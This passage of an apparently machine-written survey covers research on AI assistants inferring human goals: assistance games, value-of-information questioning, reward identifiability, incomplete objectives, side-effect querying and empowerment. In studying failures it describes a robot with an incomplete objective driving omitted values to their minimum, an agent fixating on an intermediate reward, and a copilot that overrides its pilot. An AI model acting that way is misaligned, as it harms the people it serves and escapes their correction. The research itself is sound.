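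Fern and Tadepalli call such cases pathological compared with realistic tasks, where people's actions usually reveal something about their goals. Finding the best policy is also PSPACE-complete in the helper-action model if the environment is random. The simple rule avoids this difficulty by finding a good policy rather than the best one. If each goal makes only one action acceptable in each situation, the simple rule is optimal on average.

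Fern and colleagues tested related methods with 12 graduate students. The students had to fetch objects such as wood, food or gold in a grid of 49 squares, and had to open a door before each move. An assistant used the student's moves to estimate how probable each goal was, and tried to open the right door for them.

| Assistant | Reduction in the student's actions |
|---|---|
| Opens a random door | 25% |
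| Estimates the goal (two versions) | 51% and 55% |
| Knows the goal | 78% |

Even an assistant that knew the goal couldn't save everything, because the student always opened the first door. The assistants that had to estimate the goal achieved about two-thirds of the possible saving. Some students kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did. Others took longer routes than necessary, but the savings with them were still about 50%. So the method can work even when some of its assumptions are violated, at least in a task where opening wrong doors does no harm.

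Planning further ahead helped only a little. With simulated users, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but also raised the assistant's computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. The students' ordinary moves seem to have revealed their goals quickly enough that the assistant had little need to plan how to learn more about them.

### When the person acts so as to inform

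The person in these models acts as if the assistant had nothing to learn. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share a payoff that only the person knows, and the person can also choose actions that make the goal clearer to the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as the main difference between their model and the hidden-goal model, which treats the person as part of the environment.

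Once the person's policy is fixed, however, the assistant can treat them as part of the environment again. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this case as an ordinary problem with a hidden state. Let b(θ) be the probability that the assistant gives to goal θ, and let P(a | s, θ) be the probability that someone with that goal takes action a in situation s. After seeing a, the assistant updates its belief to

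$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,P(a\mid s,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,P(a\mid s,\theta')}.$$

The person's later actions depend only on the situation and the goal. If two histories lead to the same situation and the same belief about the goal, any plan the assistant follows has the same prospects after either one. So the belief summarises everything useful that the assistant has seen. If the person's actions also depend on something else hidden, such as how tired they are, the belief has to cover that too.

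Sometimes the assistant needs even less than the full belief. In the paperclip example, the robot acts only once after watching the person, and its payoff is linear in θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that only the average value of θ matters in such cases. Suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples should act as if θ were 1/6, the average of the values from 0 to 1/3.

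In the same example, a person who acts to inform the robot recovers about 98% of the expected payoff lost because the robot doesn't know θ. Someone who works as if alone makes one of each item only if θ is exactly 0.5. In the best pair of policies, the person does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The expected total payoff is 69.00 if the person works as if alone, 69.27 if they act to inform the robot, and 69.28 if the robot knows θ from the start.

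Not knowing the goal does much more harm in a cooking game that Malik and colleagues study. A person and a robot each add one ingredient at a time, or none, and succeed only if they make exactly the right recipe. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Someone who wants soup and ignores the robot's uncertainty may start with bread, which also fits a sandwich. Pairs with such a person failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

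In the best solution, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Someone cooking alone would waste a turn by waiting, but here the robot infers from it that the person doesn't want soup, so the pair always makes the right dish.

Malik and colleagues also simulated people who make mistakes, using four recipes. When the person tried to inform the robot, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if the person sometimes chose badly. When the person didn't try to inform it, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the person made no mistakes and about 40% if the person did. A small pilot study suggested that real people do try to inform robots, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

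Finding the best pair of policies was hard in earlier work because a planner had to consider every rule that assigns an action to each possible goal. With four actions and four goals, there are 256 such rules. Malik and colleagues noticed that because the person knows the goal, the planner can take the robot's plan as given and calculate the person's best action separately for each goal. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

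### Learning the goal from a single action

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes games in which one action removes all the robot's uncertainty. In its main example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the person. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

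Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.2, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone ignoring the robot's uncertainty would always do this if they wanted A, and half the time if they wanted B. The robot's probability for A therefore rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts a block on top, which completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side and again completes B, so the person cannot get A with either move.

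This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3. Making the person more rational doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfectly rational person who ignores the robot's uncertainty would sometimes start B at the side.

The robot does better if it assumes the person is choosing actions to inform it. A person who wants B can just as easily start on top, so the side block clearly signals A. The robot then completes the right shape every time, as it would if it knew the goal.

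The paper proves that a single round of such reasoning leads to an optimal pair of policies if the reasoning gives each goal actions that no other goal shares, and if using these actions does not lower the best payoff the human and robot can reach together. Checking both conditions takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The paper's experiments are calculations without human participants. When the initial probability of A is 0.01, a side block can raise it to at most 0.02 if the robot assumes the person ignores its uncertainty. If the robot instead assumes the person is informing it, the probability approaches 1 as the person becomes more reliable.

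But this convention depends on a fine point. In the calculation, the person expects the robot to make occasional mistakes, and this slightly favours one signal over the other. If the probability of A is below 1/3 and the person expects a robot that never errs, both actions look equally good to them. A real person may not arrive at the same convention, and the payoffs show what happens if they don't. With a probability of 0.2 for A, the expected payoffs are:

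| What the robot assumes | Person ignores the robot's uncertainty | Person acts to inform |
|---|---|---|
| The person ignores its uncertainty | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The person acts to inform | 1.2 | 2 |
| Nothing, because it knows the goal | 2 | 2 |

According to the paper, a robot that looks for signals gives the person more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is true in that the person *can* get either shape, but someone who wants B and doesn't know about the signals will get the wrong one half the time. In this example, the robot should look for signals only if more than half of the people it works with use them. It therefore needs to know something about how people behave, even though a person can communicate the goal with just one action.

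### Learning a common code over many rounds

If the assistant replies only once, it doesn't need to keep a belief at all. Given the person's policy and the probabilities of the goals, each human action $a_H$ leads to one belief and therefore to a best reply:

$$\gamma_A(a_H)=\arg\max_{a_A}\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,P(a_H\mid\theta)\,r(a_H,a_A;\theta).$$

The assistant can work out these replies in advance and store them in a table with one row for each human action. If the person has ten possible actions, the table needs only ten rows, even if there are a thousand possible goals.

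In the kettle example, suppose the person can take out a mug or a bowl before the assistant acts. If they take out a mug for drinks and a bowl for food, the assistant still earns only 0.75. If the person and the assistant agree that a mug means "boil the kettle" and a bowl means "wash lettuce", the assistant earns 1. The person then takes out a mug even for soup, which is odd but works as long as taking out the wrong dish carries no penalty.

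With ten human actions, choosing the best table means selecting ten replies that together satisfy as many goals as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best result is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues derive the 63% limit on efficient learning methods from Feige's theorem.

They study T rounds in which the person's goal may change every round. The assistant sees the payoff after each reply. With their methods, the person and assistant's total shortfall from 63% of the best fixed pair of policies' payoff grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the number of rounds increases 10,000-fold, the bound on the average falls to about a tenth of its earlier value.

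In this method, the assistant keeps a separate record for each human action of how well its replies have worked, and it adapts when the best reply changes. It needs no list of goals or model of the person, but it must see how well each reply turned out, which a real person may not always tell it.

The person has the harder job, because they must calculate good pairs of policies and change their own policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Real users are very unlikely to do these calculations themselves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report no experiments.

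Learning is faster if the two agree on a code beforehand. The person plays a secret sequence of actions that warns of a change, then spells out the assistant's new table. With four actions each and 10,000 rounds, the warning takes 14 rounds and the table takes 4. The chance that the person ever plays the warning by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. The total shortfall then grows like $\sqrt{T}$, again apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. With 10,000 times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall per round falls to about a hundredth of its previous value, compared with a tenth without the code.

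These guarantees assume that the person's goals don't react to what the pair has done. If goals can change in the least helpful way after each round, no learning method can rule out a lasting loss. With three possible goals and two human actions, the pair can lose at least 1/6 per round on average compared with the best fixed pair of policies, however long they practise.

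## Which of a person's values must the assistant learn, and which omissions do harm?

The assistants in the previous section mostly chose from a list of possible goals. But people also care about many things they don't mention when they ask for help, such as cost, noise or a clean carpet. Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, answers or behaviour. An assistant needs far less information if it learns only the values relevant to its decisions, but it can do great harm if it leaves out a value that its actions affect.

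### What a question is worth

An assistant that always asks whichever question most reduces its uncertainty may waste the person's time. In the kettle example, it would ask "A drink or food?" instead of "Is it salad?", although only the answer about salad would change what it does.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that avoids this. For each question, the assistant calculates the value of information and subtracts a penalty for the time and effort the person would spend answering. It asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

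An answer can also matter because it gives permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no positive information value if its answer doesn't change the assistant's belief, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. For example, an assistant may be certain which flight someone wants but still need permission to pay for it.

A question is less useful if people sometimes answer it wrongly. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives a threshold for a choice between two options where a mistake loses 1 and both answers are equally likely to be wrong. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake without asking is greater than the chance of a wrong answer plus the loss from asking itself. Without asking "Is it salad?", the assistant has a 25% chance of a mistake, so if 10% of answers are wrong, the question is worth asking only if asking itself loses less than 0.15.

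Dong and colleagues' rule looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful together. Suppose the assistant can ask only "Is it a drink?" and "Is it made from leaves?" Tea and salad are both made from leaves, so whichever question the assistant asks, and whatever the answer, the kettle is still at least as good as any other choice. Each question alone is therefore worth nothing, and an assistant following the rule would ask neither, even though the two together identify salad and are worth 0.25.

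### Choosing a question without probabilities

An assistant may have no reliable probabilities for what a person wants. It can then choose the question that limits its worst possible loss. Let u(q, θ) be the payoff when the person wants θ and the assistant asks question q and acts on the answer. The minimax-regret question is the one that minimises

$$\max_{\theta}\max_{q'}\big[u(q',\theta)-u(q,\theta)\big],$$

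which is the most that the assistant could lose by asking q instead of some better question q′.

In the kitchen example, asking "Is it salad?" always leads to a payoff of 1, so its maximum regret is 0. If the assistant asks "Is it tea?" and hears "no", it can still choose wrongly and lose 1. The assistant can therefore use minimax regret to pick the useful question without knowing the odds. But minimax regret doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case is. If someone wants salad only one day in fifty, the answer raises the average payoff by 0.02, but the maximum regret of not asking is still 1.

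### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even unlimited data may not settle what a person values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for reward functions, which give a number to every step in a course of events. A reward function is only partially identifiable if others fit the data equally well.

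Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce, and g(R) what the assistant wants to work out, such as the best plan. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R)=f(R')\;\Rightarrow\; g(R)=g(R')$$

for every pair of reward functions. The assistant then can't tell R from R′, but doesn't need to.

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what various kinds of data leave open about a person's values. In one case, a person usually chooses well but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, with probabilities that follow an exponential formula like those in earlier sections. Observing this person's choices does not reveal two kinds of difference in values.

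One is a shift of reward between steps. Suppose R′ is the same as R except that it adds 5 when the person picks up a cup and subtracts 5 when they put it down. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, every plan that ends with the cup put down has the same total under both. More generally, a reward function can differ by

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where s and s′ are the situations before and after action a, γ is the weight on the next step's reward, and Φ gives each situation any number, with 0 for final ones. The additions cancel along the way and change the total of every plan from the same starting point by the same amount. The best plans therefore stay the same in any environment, and the assistant can ignore the difference.

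The other hidden difference concerns uncertain outcomes. Suppose a bus is late half the time. One commuter values the ride at 4, late or not, while another values it at 8 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. A taxi is worth 3 to both. Both take the bus, which is worth 4 on average to each of them, and an assistant that books their journeys can treat them alike. But if roadworks make every bus late, the first should still take the bus and the second should take a taxi, and the assistant cannot tell from their earlier choices which commuter is which.

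Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. The assistant's estimate of a person's rewards may be arbitrarily wrong wherever the new environment differs from the one in which the assistant learned, even if the estimate fits everything the person did before.

The assistant could ask each commuter to choose between a late bus and a taxi, but knowing how they rank the options isn't always enough. One commuter might value an on-time bus at 8, a taxi at 3 and a late bus at 0, while another values them at 4, 3 and 0. Both rank the options in the same order. If half the buses are late, the first commuter should take the bus, which is worth 4 to them on average, and the second should take a taxi, because the bus is worth only 2 to them.

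A person's mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. If both people's choices follow the exponential formula with τ = 1, the first chooses an on-time bus over a taxi 99% of the time and the second does so 73% of the time, which shows that the first prefers the bus more strongly. This works only if people make mistakes in the way the formula describes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely do so exactly. Their results also assume unlimited data.

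### Learning only what separates the best plans

If the assistant needs a good plan for only one environment, it can focus on the values that distinguish the best candidate plans. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method for this. In its example, a robot collects food for a person but can move only four steps, and it doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Only two plans could be the best. Both collect the cherry and skip the pear, and they differ only in the apple and the corn, so the robot needs to ask two questions instead of four.

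The method first finds two plausible plans, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in total reward, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain. It then asks the question that is most informative about this difference. The cherry's value appears in both totals, so it cancels.

In one simulated task, a swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 simulated ratings of its behaviour, its regret was 2.4 with this method, 11.8 with random questions, and 13.3 with questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the whole reward. The method learned the parts of the reward that mattered for the plan, though its overall model of the reward was not always more accurate. It took about 40 hours of computing, compared with 2 to 3 for the simpler methods, and it did worse than random questions in a few other tasks.

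Learning this selectively has the same weakness as watching the commuters. If someone removes a wall and the robot can now reach the pear, it won't know whether the person likes pears. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward model for use in other environments, and suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead.

### When should an assistant ask?

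Recent studies apply the value of information to language models. In Dong and colleagues' method, the model estimates the probability of each possible intention, simulates answers to each question, and calculates whether asking is worthwhile. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 and a correct animal guess 1. An assistant that keeps asking until it is 90% confident treats these two cases alike, but one that calculates the value of information would ask more questions about the diagnosis.

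Their method matched or beat the best rival method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the rivals for each condition. But it did badly when questions were expensive. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the games with animals and diseases:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
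| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking a question was 0.20, the best competing method asked none. An assistant that correctly estimated the value of its questions would do at least as well on average, so the model probably overestimated how much some answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

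Sometimes an assistant can act first and let the person correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility. Suppose the kitchen assistant has time to switch from the kettle to the lettuce. Asking "Is it salad?" always subtracts 0.1 from the value of the result, while a correction subtracts 0.2 but is needed only 25% of the time. Asking first yields 0.9 on average, and acting first yields 0.95. Asking first becomes better once a correction subtracts more than 0.4, for instance because the assistant has wasted ingredients.

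Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on ambiguous questions with simulated users. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on reducing uncertainty gave almost equally correct answers but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model, only their method needed fewer clarifications in total when users could correct it. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, more reasoning did not make up for the missing calculation. It asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers were less correct.

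The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking questions during a long task as a value-of-information problem, with interruption and delay among the drawbacks of asking. If the kitchen assistant asks about salad after it has used up its time on the kettle, the answer comes too late to help.

### Personalising from a few answers

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their method on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk and likes drinks served first. The assistant didn't know such preferences at the start, but it satisfied about 50% of them by asking a few well-chosen questions. An assistant that always asked did only slightly better, with 11 times as many questions.

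The assistant did better when it also had examples of other users' preferences. It then satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, while a model trained to ask good questions in this task satisfied 44%, even though it asked five times as many questions. So a few answers combined with knowledge of what other people tend to want can be more useful than many answers alone.

Even so, the best version failed to satisfy more than 40% of preferences. The users were simulated and answered questions from a fixed list of preferences. Real people may not know what they want until they see it, and some of their preferences may be unlike any in the examples.

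### Proposals that people can evaluate

An assistant can also learn what a person wants by proposing something and seeing whether they accept it. But a person may reject a good proposal because it is too hard to check, as with a long rewrite of a computer program. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the chance of acceptance as

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]}}.$$

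Here ΔV is the improvement the proposal would bring, d is the size of the change, and g(d) describes how the difficulty of checking grows with size. The number ρ measures how much this difficulty puts the person off, and κ measures how decisively they respond.

For example, let κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, ΔV = d and g(d) = d². The person accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, one of size 2 half the time, and one of size 3 only 18% of the time. The expected improvements are 0.62, 1 and 0.55, so the largest change does the least good on average. But the assistant learns the most about ρ by proposing a change of about size 3. The person barely notices the difficulty of much smaller changes and almost always rejects much larger ones, so the assistant learns little from their response to either. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the person will probably reject the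 proposal that is most informative about ρ.

In one simulation, an assistant planned two proposals ahead and considered what it would learn from each response. When large changes were hard to check, it led the simulated person to their preferred result 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that planned only one proposal ahead. When large changes were easier to check, it did no better than simpler assistants and sometimes did worse.

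In another test, the assistant could make two proposals, and it did best by using the first to find out which of two goals the person preferred. It reached the preferred goal 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for an assistant that planned equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn. But the average final payoff rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, because the preferred goal was worth 5 and the other 4. Learning exactly what someone prefers adds little when they like the alternatives almost as well.

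### What happens when an objective leaves something out

Nobody can list everything a person values. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem to writing contracts, which routinely fail to cover every situation, and concludes that AI researchers should design systems on the assumption that the stated objective is imperfect. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm an incomplete objective can do.

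In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, $s_1,\dots,s_L$. The person's payoff U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum, $b_i$. A robot pursues an objective that rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one.

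Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

This isn't always a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that for every payoff level u, the set of possible states with a payoff of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. Then for any level u, however low, the robot eventually brings the payoff down to u or below if some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind, whatever method the robot uses to pursue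 it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the compactness condition is necessary for this result.

For example, suppose the robot divides 10 units between two goods. The person's payoff is ln a + ln b, but the robot's objective includes only a. The division starts at 2 and 8:

| Units of a | Units of b | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
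| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the robot helps, because the person has too little of a. The payoff is highest at an even split and falls below its starting value once a exceeds 8. If b can't fall below 1, the final payoff is 2.20. If b can get arbitrarily close to 0, the payoff falls without limit. The theorem requires a payoff defined for all real numbers, but the example satisfies its conditions if we treat ln a and ln b as the attributes.

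Omitting b is dangerous here because each unit of b becomes more valuable as b gets scarcer, while extra units of a become less valuable. If the payoff were a + b, every division would be worth 10 and the omission would do no harm.

Wrongly including a value can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an objective that gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage. In its main example, the best policy for that objective is to stay at that stage and never pursue the real goal. A kitchen assistant that valued boiling water for its own sake might keep boiling water and never make the tea.

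Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for an incomplete objective, one of which is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If its objective values the other attributes as the person does, any gain in the objective is then a gain for the person. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for the person to update the objective regularly. At the start of the example, an extra unit of a is worth about 1/2 to the person and an extra unit of b only 1/8, so the objective should include a. At the even split, an extra unit of either is worth 1/5, and the person should stop the robot. The robot can therefore reach the best result without ever learning that the person values b, provided it doesn't waste resources and the person checks often enough. If the robot raises a from 2 to 9.99 between two checks,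 the person finds out too late.

A less powerful robot would also do less damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly a system pursues a flawed objective.

### Which side effects to ask about

An assistant may ignore a value if none of the actions it is considering affects that value, but not merely because it knows nothing about it. For example, an assistant choosing between direct flights doesn't need to know how someone feels about long layovers. But if it can also book flights with stops and compares only prices, it will accept a ten-hour layover to save a dollar. An assistant can also ignore a value that all its options affect equally, like the value of the cherry in the robot example.

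Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, turn this idea into a method for choosing questions. Their robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It does not change an uncertain feature until the person gives permission. It asks only about features that at least one of the best plans would change, so that it doesn't tire the person with questions.

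In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes require opening a door, and the shorter ones also require moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. The robot doesn't need to ask about a third box or another door, because no best plan would change either, whatever the person permits.

The robot identifies the relevant features by planning repeatedly. It first finds the best plan assuming it may change every uncertain feature. This plan dirties the carpet, so the robot adds the carpet to its list of relevant features. It then plans again without being allowed to dirty the carpet, which adds the first box and the door. It repeats this with different combinations of forbidden features until no new relevant features appear. Zhang, Durfee and Singh prove that this procedure finds every plan that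 could be the best one for some set of permissions. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of relevant features rather than the number of uncertain ones.

The robot may still have more relevant features than it can ask about, so it chooses between them by minimax regret. Suppose the plans have the following values, and the robot already knows a long detour that changes nothing:

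| Plan | What it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Move the first box | First box, door | 8 |
| Move the second box | Second box, door | 7 |
| Walk around the boxes | Door | 6 |
| Take the detour | Nothing | 2 |

If the robot can ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the person forbids dirtying the carpet but would have allowed the robot to open the door and move the first box. The robot then walks around the boxes for a value of 6, when asking about the first box and the door would have led to 8, so its maximum regret is 2. If it asks about the first box and the door instead, the person may forbid both but not mind a dirty carpet. The robot then takes the detour for a value of 2 when it could have had 10, so its regret is 8.

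Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. The method always found the question with the smallest maximum regret. Its advantage over a quicker rule of thumb was greatest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant features. A poorly chosen question can lead the robot to take a longer route than necessary, but it can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes nothing without permission.

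If the robot knows no safe plan at the start, it has to ask questions until it finds one or can show that none exists. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a sequel by the same researchers, looks for the order that requires the fewest questions on average.

These methods assume that the robot has a complete list of features and an accurate model of how its actions affect them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers what happens when that model is incomplete. In one example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't include this effect. For the same reason, the robot can't ask for permission first. The paper proposes reducing such damage by having the robot learn from the person's feedback or by having someone change the environment.

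## Can an assistant help without learning the goal at all?

An assistant can unlock a door without knowing where the person behind it wants to go. Assistance by empowerment generalises this idea. The assistant tries to increase how much a person's own actions influence what happens next, without estimating what that person wants.

### Empowerment in a room with one door

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. They treated the world as a communication channel, with actions going in and situations coming out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

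$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s),\qquad I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s).$$

Here s is the current situation, A is the person's action or series of actions, and S′ is the situation that follows. The mutual information I is the entropy of S′ minus the entropy that remains once A is known. The maximum is over every way the person could choose actions, regardless of how they usually choose.

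Suppose someone in a room with one door can either stay or try the door. If the door is locked, they end up in the room either way, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If it is unlocked, each action leads to a different outcome, and their empowerment is 1 bit. If it is unlocked but jams half the time, their empowerment is 0.32 bits. They reach this maximum by trying the door 40% of the time. The outcome then has an entropy of 0.72 bits, but 0.4 bits of that come from the random jamming rather than the person's choice.

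When nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. If the person can reach 4 places inside the room and the door leads to 12 more, unlocking it raises their empowerment from 2 bits to 4. A second door to the same 12 places adds nothing, and neither does a door too small for the person.

### Clearing a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to train assistants. In their first experiment, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant can move the blocks. It estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 series of moves and counting the distinct results. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the person's goal, with 100 trials for each starting position:

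| Assistant | Success from a corner | Steps | Success from the centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Same, but the true goal is not a candidate | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

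Step counts are averages over successful trials. Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block and made no moves that could correct the assistant. The empowering assistant never got stuck like this, but from the centre the person needed about 2.5 times as many steps as with an assistant that knew the goal.

Ignoring the goal can be much worse than that. In the kettle example, hot water makes three dishes possible and washed lettuce makes only one, so an assistant that maximises empowerment always boils the kettle. If someone wants salad 90% of the time, the assistant earns 0.1 on average, whereas washing lettuce would earn 0.9. Du and colleagues accept that empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer goals accurately, and they suggest combining the two.

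Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to steer a simulated lunar lander with the help of an AI copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live training, so they gave the copilot a bonus for a rough substitute, the variance of the lander's final position over 10 random simulated flights. Each participant played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it.

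Both copilots also received rewards for landing at the right site during training, so this experiment doesn't show what empowerment can do alone. When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Landing is the purpose of the game, but it ends the lander's freedom to move.

### Influence that a person actually uses

A person's empowerment includes influence that they would never use, because it is the maximum mutual information over all the ways they could act. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead consider effective empowerment, the mutual information under the way the person actually acts. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the maximum "potential" empowerment to distinguish the two.

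If someone tries the unlocked door 10% of the time, their effective empowerment is 0.47 bits instead of 1. If they always leave, it is 0, because their action is certain. An assistant that considered only this person would see no benefit in unlocking the door. It would see a benefit if it considered many people, or one person with varying goals, because they would sometimes leave and sometimes stay.

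Myers and colleagues' assistant maximises effective empowerment over time:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t I(a_t;s^+\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's action at step t, and $s^+$ is the situation a random number of steps later. The closer γ is to 1, the larger that number tends to be.

Their theorem connects this quantity to J, the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is close enough to 1, then

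$$J\ge\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the guaranteed reward.

The proof has two main steps. First, in the long run, an action can carry no more information about the future than about the person's goal. Second, a person's actions can carry much information about the goal only if the person strongly prefers some actions to others, which requires good actions to earn a high reward.

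The theorem assumes that the person's mistakes follow the exponential formula from earlier sections, that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all situations, and that every situation remains reachable. The second assumption is unrealistic for most people, who care a lot about a few things and not at all about many others. The third leaves out irreversible events, such as breaking a vase. Even when all three hold, the theorem gives only a minimum for the average reward. It doesn't show that an assistant that maximises empowerment also maximises reward or helps with any particular goal.

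To estimate effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to pick out which future situation followed a given moment. One network sees the person's action and another doesn't. The difference between their outputs estimates

$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)},$$

apart from a constant. If an action makes a future situation four times as likely as it would otherwise be, this comes to 2 bits. The assistant receives the estimate as its reward.

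In grids with many blocks, this method did much better than Du and colleagues' substitute, which did worse than random moves. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked with an imitation of human play:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers the reward | Earlier substitute | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
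| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant scored highest in all three kitchens, but two of the three rival methods were weak competition. In every kitchen, they barely beat a random partner or did worse than one. In one game, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. Following the person's lead increased that person's influence, but it may have delayed the soup.

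### Coding assistants that stop at a choice

A programmer who accepts a long suggestion from a coding assistant may then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to write the predictable part and then stop.

Their method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how likely the rest is. It keeps the longest continuation ℓ that satisfies

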